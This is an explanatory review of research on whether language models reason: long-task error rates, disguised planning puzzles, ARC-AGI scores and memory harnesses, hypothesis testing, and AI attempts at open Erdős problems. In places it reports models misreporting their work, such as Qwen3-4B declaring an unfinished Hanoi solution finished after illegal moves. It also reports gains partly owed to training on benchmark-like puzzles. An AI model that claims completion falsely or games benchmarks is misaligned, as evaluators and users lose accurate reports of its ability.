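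Nearly all the models tested got the first total right. But when they had to answer without written steps, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words more than half the time. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual words also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at the hundredth word. The more mistakes the researchers planted, the more new ones the models made. Earlier text can also hurt performance when it is correct, an effect Golikov and colleagues measured with unrelated competition problems.

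Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept the same accuracy at the hundredth word even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right answer instead of a plausible continuation of a conversation full of errors. The thinking models also didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing the history helped the ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

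In another test, models got the whole list of words at once. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. The next table shows the longest lists that reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the value of *p* that would produce each result if the simple formula held.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
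|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 added a list five times as long as Claude's, though their implied error rates differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. This supports the paper's main argument that progress can look slow on short problems while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. A later section covers measurements of that length on real work. But adding numbers is unusually easy, because a model can add them in any order or in groups, and there is only one sensible thing to do at each step.

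### Stacking blocks in disguise

Planning is harder to test because the model has to find the steps itself. In Blocksworld, a classic problem in AI research, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A good planner moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The obvious move after clearing A is to put it on B right away, but then A has to come off again before B can go onto C.

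*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 such problems with three to five blocks. It also tested them on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems and logic but changes the words. For example, "put A on B" might become "A praises B", with all the rules restated in the new vocabulary. The results below are from tests without worked examples.

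| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The ordinary chat models apparently relied on the familiar wording. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised problems back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a week earlier, was the first model to do well on either version, but its score was still 45 percentage points lower on the disguised one. It solved 37.3% of the problems in a new version, which used random strings for names and a more formal prompt in case the model had seen the disguised problems in training.

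Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems in ordinary wording, which need at least 20 steps. Its score fell from 97.8% on the original problems to 23.6%, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28 steps. Accumulating errors can't account for a drop this large. The original problems took between 2 and 16 steps. Even if they had all taken only 2, the model's accuracy would have been 98.9% per step, and the same accuracy per step would predict a score of at least 64% on 40-step plans. So the individual steps must have become harder, presumably because more blocks mean more possible moves to consider. The model may also have run out of thinking time, since its use of reasoning tokens leveled off on longer problems.

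The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview labeled 27% of them unsolvable. For 54%, it produced a full plan that couldn't work, and for the rest it returned an empty plan. On the version with random names, it labeled 11.5% of the solvable problems unsolvable.

Cost was another objection. A hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview and 65 cents with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer and guarantees that its plans are correct. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend having a language model translate problems into a form such a program can use, or pairing the model with a program that checks its plans. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs a reliable plan, but it isn't evidence about whether the model itself can reason.

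### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how the next generation of reasoning models performed on longer puzzles. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

In Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare third peg. You can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, you first have to move all the others to the spare peg, then move them back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

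Checker Jumping has *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap between the colors. The two colors have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle is a form of Blocksworld.

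Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. Past a certain size, which for Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

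Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room to write more. Giving them a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely changed where they failed. The researchers concluded that current models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond some level of complexity. Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He took the results as more evidence that even the latest reasoning models don't reason reliably outside their training distribution.

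### Is it a collapse?

In Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse as disks are added. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves five disks 90% of the time would solve six 81% of the time, seven 66%, eight 43%, nine 19% and ten 3%.

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts and failed at nine disks. The formula predicts a success rate of about 3% at nine disks, or roughly one success in 25 attempts, so getting none would be unremarkable. *A model of errors in transformers* reached a similar conclusion with a more careful test, which required the first part of a ten-disk solution and labeled the disks in random order to prevent recall. Accuracy again fell steeply, and small random errors accounted for the drop.

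Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that long answers fail because the model picks tokens partly at random. When they made R1 always choose the most likely token, it still failed, and slightly earlier. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most likely token can also be wrong.

The models probably already knew the method for Tower of Hanoi, so if slips in execution cause the failures, it makes sense that instructions didn't help. For Checker Jumping, the supplied method was a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. The model still had to do nearly all the work, so the Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence that models can't follow instructions.

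Some of the Apple results don't fit a constant error rate. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, even though each move follows the same simple rule. River Crossing fits even less well. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth. At a constant error rate, a model that scores below 5% on 11 moves would get fewer than 76% of the individual moves right. Yet the same model was almost perfect on the 31 moves of five-disk Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data, which would mean that unfamiliarity matters more than length.

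### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) argued in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. One objection was that the models had no room to write out long solutions. They could write at most 64,000 tokens, or about 6,400 moves at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

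| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit makes 13 or more disks impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from their revised paper. It can't explain failures at 8 or 10 disks. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that models stop before reaching it, and quotes one model's output, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may happen in some attempts, but stopping early would leave a correct list unfinished, and the simulator found wrong moves near the start. With 10 disks, the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves, or 1,000 tokens.

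*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a mistake. Qwen3-4B, a small model run without its thinking mode, had to solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi in 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. After 40 more moves, many of them illegal, it wrote at move 63 that it had finished.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The revised paper leaves out those cases and notes that a boat for four would change the nature of the puzzle. One pair could then stay in the boat and ferry the others across, a pair at a time. The models still did poorly on the solvable puzzles, mostly failing from three pairs upward.

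Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning, much as using software in an exam on integration shows little about a student's understanding. The programs do suggest that the models knew the method, and so didn't fail on long lists of moves because they misunderstood the puzzle. But recalling a textbook program is poor evidence that a model could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

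*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment with prompts that split the solution into stages. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer didn't fully explain their failures.

### A million moves without a mistake

If the failures come from occasional slips, checking each move should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system generated several answers for each move and chose one by vote before going on to the next.

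A model that gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. If each move is instead decided by vote, with the first answer to get three votes winning, a mistake happens only when a wrong answer gets three votes before the right one does. If errors are independent, that happens at most about once in 100 million moves, so the system would finish all million moves without a mistake about 99% of the time.

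The designers had already divided the problem into single moves, so the result is better evidence of reliable execution than of planning. It also depends on errors being scattered. In the experiment, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, though the right answer always won. *LEAD* (2026) describes a case in which voting failed. It gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the best strategy for Checker Jumping, and the models' errors clustered on a few hard steps. Voting fails on such steps, as it did on some questions in 2022, because it favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

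### Length, noise and contradiction

Problems that need more steps usually have other difficulties too, such as more possible moves or more irrelevant detail. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from these other difficulties in 16 openly available models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The prompts contained rules of the form "If X then Y" with random made-up names, and the models had to say whether a statement was true, false or indeterminate.

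In the test of length, a chain of up to 128 rules led from a given fact to the statement in question. Most models scored 95% or more on the longest chains, and the lowest score was 70%. In the test of noise, the researchers added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-rule chain. Most models again did well, but a few fell to between 65% and 90%. In the last test, an added premise contradicted a step in the middle of a five-rule chain, and the researchers counted only "indeterminate" as correct. All seven chat models scored zero or almost zero, while the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

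Islam and colleagues conclude that contradictions are a bigger weakness than length. But the right answer was "true" for every question about length and noise, and never for one about contradictions. A model that always answered "true" would score 100% on length and noise and zero on contradictions, and several of the chat models scored almost exactly that. Their perfect scores on 128-step chains are therefore no evidence that they followed the chains.

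The contradiction scores are hard to interpret too. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt didn't tell models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. The reasoning models at least varied their answers, so their results on length are somewhat more informative. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 85% of the 128-step chains right, which implies about 99.9% accuracy per step. A better test would remove one rule from half of the chains, so that a model would have to follow each one to determine whether the chain reached the end.

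## Can models solve kinds of problem they have not met before?

In March 2026, the best language models scored under 1% on a set of simple games with unfamiliar rules. By September, the strongest model was finishing most levels in fewer moves than a typical person, as long as it could keep its earlier reasoning. It had also solved a few open problems in mathematics. These results are better evidence of general reasoning than success on altered textbook problems. But some of the gain on puzzles may come from training on similar ones, and a correct answer doesn't always mean the model found the intended rule.

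### How an ARC puzzle works

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it hasn't practiced. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each color. Here is a small invented example, in which 0 is an empty cell.

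```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid
0 3 0     0 0 0      2 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 7  →  0 0 0      6 0 0  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     5 3 0      0 0 0     2 0 7      0 4 0     ? ? ?
```

The colored cells fall to the bottom. In the new grid, the 6 drops into the bottom row and the upper 4 lands on the lower one, so the rows of the answer are 000, 040 and 640. Neither example has two colored cells in one column, so the solver must assume that falling objects stack. ARC relies on basic ideas of this sort, about objects, numbers and space, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Its grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

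This original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. One of them is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it.

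The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the model takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. A model could therefore finish every level and still score 63%, if it took about 26% more actions than the baseline.

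The Decoder describes that baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person wouldn't score 100%, even though people have solved every game. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 3% to 92%, and from 0.5% to 63%

These are scores from ARC Prize's own tests, mostly on puzzles that it doesn't publish.

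| Version | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview, high effort) | December 2024 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
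| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

(The best launch score for ARC-AGI-3 was at first 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize later revised the figure for Opus 4.6 upward.)

Success on one version of ARC-AGI has been a poor guide to success on the next. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC-AGI-1, but the released model scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 Sol mastered ARC-AGI-2 but did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Each version was designed to be harder than the last, so some drop was inevitable, but drops this large suggest that part of what models had learned was specific to the earlier puzzles. Later models caught up quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in about 14 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year.

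### Why Astra has two scores

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a second score of 99.9% for the same model on the same hidden games. The two tests used different harnesses, which controlled what the model could remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the record when it gets too long (compaction).

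OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, July 2026) reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were dropped too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

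The effect on Astra was larger still, as these results for different levels of reasoning effort show.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra hardly needed the extra effort. Under the standard harness, more effort mostly helped, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps, without hidden reasoning, it put more of its thinking into notes it could keep.

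The standard score is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game, because the people who set the human baseline also remembered their plans between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

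Some harnesses solve much of the problem for the model. With a harness that people had designed by hand for a known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but general features available to every customer are fair. That seems right, and by that standard the Provider Adapter is fair. However, the reasoning it preserves is hidden, so ARC Prize can't inspect what the model remembered.

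Astra's visible notes do suggest that it was working out how the games operate. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's state. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. (This comparison uses the median of the players who completed each level, which is an easier standard than the second-best of ten.)

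ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency for longer. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. Counting actions also leaves out any earlier practice on similar games, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

### Right answer, wrong rule

A model can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its designer intended. Suppose each digit stands for a color, and the row 2 4 7 becomes 4, while 1 6 9 becomes 6. The intended rule is to take the color in the middle position, but 4 and 6 are also the medians of their rows. For the row 8 3 5, the intended rule gives 3, while taking the median gives 5. The digits' numerical values should not matter because they only label colors, but a model that reads the grid as text can still use them.

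Beger and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles based on 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for each puzzle's finished grid and the rule behind it. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people, who saw the puzzles as images. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. On a puzzle about the middle color, Claude gave a rule that involved finding the rarest values, sorting them, and taking the second smallest, which happened to produce the right answer.

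The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the total for people would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could easily be smaller than 20 points. People might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits, but nobody has tested this. The models' rules also varied between attempts. When each model solved 48 of the puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times on only a little over half of the puzzles that the researchers could compare.

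A model that finds an unintended rule may still be reasoning well, since it takes some skill to find a pattern that explains all the examples. But the rule may fail on the next puzzle. A model that relies on the order of the digits, for example, hasn't learned anything about middles that would help it with a picture or a row of real objects.

When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the ideas, whereas in the other format it overstated it. With Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often understood the change but failed to produce the resulting grid, partly because models had trouble reading the grid's size.

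These models date from 2025, and nobody has published a similar analysis of the rules behind the newest scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model is less likely to succeed by luck with a wrong idea about the rules, because the mistake tends to show up within a few moves.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers can train models on ARC-style puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, and this clearly works to some extent. The best entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition used a language model trained on many altered versions of the public puzzles, then trained further on each test puzzle's own examples. It scored about 54% on ARC-AGI-1.

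Beger and colleagues found signs of such practice in GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from an average of 79% over two runs to 65%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from 23% to 15%. They conclude that training on ARC had made the model too dependent on the usual digits. Symbols might also be harder for a network to process for other reasons, and repeating the test on puzzles that have never appeared in digits would help to check this. Practice can't fully explain the model's success, though, because its 65% with symbols is about what people average on the same set (64%).

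For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 led on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize attributed to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Witness, and that its gain over the previous Opus was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

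One would expect this if Anthropic had trained the model on common types of puzzle game, which it could have done after ARC-AGI-3 made its format public. It would be a milder form of the "shallow generalization" that Spiesberger and colleagues found after training a model on benchmark duplicates. But we can't tell from Witness what was in the training data, and one game is weak evidence. Witness also came before Astra, whose gain was larger. Until somebody tests Astra on games unlike those in ARC-AGI-3, it will be hard to say how much of its 99.9% comes from practice and how much from a general ability to learn.

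### Finding a rule by experiment

Scientists have to choose their own evidence, which the first two versions of ARC don't require. Eggsyntax and ncase's *Numberwang* (2025) tested this with hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. The model sees three lists that follow a rule, for example:

[3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18], [7, 7, 14, 21] and [4, 4, 8]

It then proposes hypotheses and writes five lists to test them. After it gets feedback on which lists follow the rule, it can revise its hypotheses and try again, for up to 19 rounds. In this case, the rule is that each number after the first either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the previous two. Someone who guessed "multiples of the first number" could test [5, 5, 20], which fits the guess but breaks the rule.

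Eleven models from 2024 each tried to find ten rules, and on average they found 11% of them. Four models found none, five found one, o1-preview found three, and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found four. Claude's lead is doubtful, because it found only three in reruns and the researchers had mostly used it to refine the prompt. The researchers had no proper human comparison, but in four informal rounds with similar rules, they found each other's rule in 2 to 11 turns.

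In about a quarter of cases, mainly with smaller models, the response wasn't in a readable format, which is weak evidence about reasoning. Apart from these formatting errors, the main failure was confirmation bias. If the rule is that numbers must increase, a model might guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test [8, 10, 12]. That list passes under either rule, whereas testing [1, 2, 7] would expose the mistake. The prompt told models to look for tests that could prove them wrong, but they often didn't. When the results contradicted a hypothesis, some models added special cases to it instead of giving it up.

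The test was very small, with only ten rules, and some of them were probably familiar to the models. One of the harder rules was a variation on a famous number sequence, and models did better on it than the researchers had expected.

Researchers designed the larger successor to remove this problem. A program generates a small world whose objects, properties and laws all have made-up names. There might be eight "zorples", each with some amount of "zibblosity", which doubles when you "splorficate" the zorple. The model picks experiments, an automated assistant reports the results, and at the end the researchers check whether the model has found the laws. The model can't have read about this world, so any success has to come from the experiments and from general knowledge of how to run them.

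The results are not yet published. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax's overview of the project, says only that models can do this sort of research in simple invented worlds, but unreliably. Eggsyntax now considers the original question settled and sees no fundamental limit in the design of language models. Other researchers can't judge that conclusion without knowing how complex the worlds were and how often the models failed.

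A later test suggests that some of the old weakness persists. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* asked models to find a secret rule about playing cards by proposing one card at a time and deciding when to commit to an answer. Their performance varied widely, and all were overconfident. A model's caution affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the rule.

### Problems that nobody had solved

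Open problems in mathematics are another way to rule out recall, because no solution exists for the model to have seen. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalog of them. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and some went unsolved only because hardly anyone had tried them. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom therefore chose 68 that he considered important and hard, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. One is to find the smallest number of colors needed to paint every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians knew only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7.

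Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Astra solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

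| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

The first two successes were clearly not luck. The other three show that a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on another. But most of the remaining problems were also attempted two to five times without success. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

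A failure here doesn't prove that a model couldn't find the mathematical idea, because translating a proof into Lean can itself be a huge task. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original proof only cited.

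These problems are new in a different sense from the ARC games. Their answers were unknown, but proving theorems is familiar work for models because they train on large amounts of mathematics. A model could solve one by persistently applying a known method, though some solutions seem to involve more. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques soon solved other important problems. Applying knowledge where nobody had thought to use it comes close to meeting the two-part definition of general reasoning. But it is far from showing that the same model could reason equally well in a field with few written examples and no automatic way to check its work.

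### Who has checked the proofs?

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, mistakenly claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature that he hadn't known about.

Later claims have had better support. All five of Astra's solutions in Epoch's attempts passed Comparator, a checker that the organization behind Lean designed to resist cheating. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 50 of the 68 formal statements came from an open collection maintained by Google DeepMind, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch had produced with AI. Mathematicians had not yet studied the solutions when Epoch announced them.

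On August 1, OpenAI announced ten other results from Astra, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the next day that none had been peer reviewed, and that mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements correctly expressed the intended problems.

In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further proofs. Many have Lean versions, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. The release solved many of Epoch AI's 68 problems. By October 29, Epoch listed 17 as solved, with or without AI, and linked to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs for those in the release.

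The 17 can't be compared with Astra's 2, because OpenAI's proofs didn't come from a test with a fixed budget. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* made a similar objection to the August results. Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged that the company also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI hadn't said how many, what the failures cost, or how much human guidance the model received.

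## Do gains in reasoning carry over to other abilities?

Language models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at nearly everything else researchers measure. This doesn't show that better reasoning causes the other gains, because newer and larger models improve at most tasks at once, for many reasons. Training a model on one skill and testing it on others provides better evidence. When researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, its scores in science and programming rose about half as much as its scores in mathematics, but its ability to follow instructions hardly improved. When they trained the same model to imitate worked solutions instead, it did much worse on several other tests.

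### How three benchmarks become one dimension

Suppose researchers test many models on three benchmarks, and the scores on each pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across the models.

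The researchers first rescale each benchmark's scores to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Because the benchmarks are all equally related here, the best weighted sum treats them equally, and its variance is:

(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. This one dimension therefore accounts for 2.6 / 3, or about 87%, of the variance. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would account for 33%. With 12 benchmarks and the same correlation of 0.8, it would account for 82%, so percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks aren't strictly comparable.

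Factor analysis is a related method that tries to set aside the part of each score specific to one test, including random error. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, general intelligence. Researchers have looked for a similar general capability factor in language models. Factor analysis only shows that scores vary together, and people have to decide what the factor represents.

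### One ability or several?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (predicting the next word of ordinary text).

The label "reasoning" fits that factor only loosely. Mathematics and abstract pattern problems were closely tied to it, but so were tests of social bias and of common misconceptions, while two tests of deduction were less closely tied. The statistical model also fit the data rather poorly, as one might expect with 29 language models, though a second method better suited to small samples gave a similar grouping.

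Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modeling (−0.50). This suggests that the same training can improve one ability and harm another, although instruction-trained models may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), used 591 models and 12 tests and found one dominant factor. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

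The choice of tests and models gives us reason to expect a higher figure for language models, even if their abilities are no more unified than ours. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Many of the models were also probably variants of a few popular ones. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing their names, but two models with different names can still share most of their training.

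They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure whether it was intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned. A model could do well on all 12 tests because it had learned a lot about each subject, without being any better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The first component, which reflects general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They labeled the second component "reasoning" because it emphasized mathematics and programming. But principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so the second component measures how much better or worse a model does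 at those subjects than its general ability would suggest. General ability could still explain most of the variation in mathematics scores.

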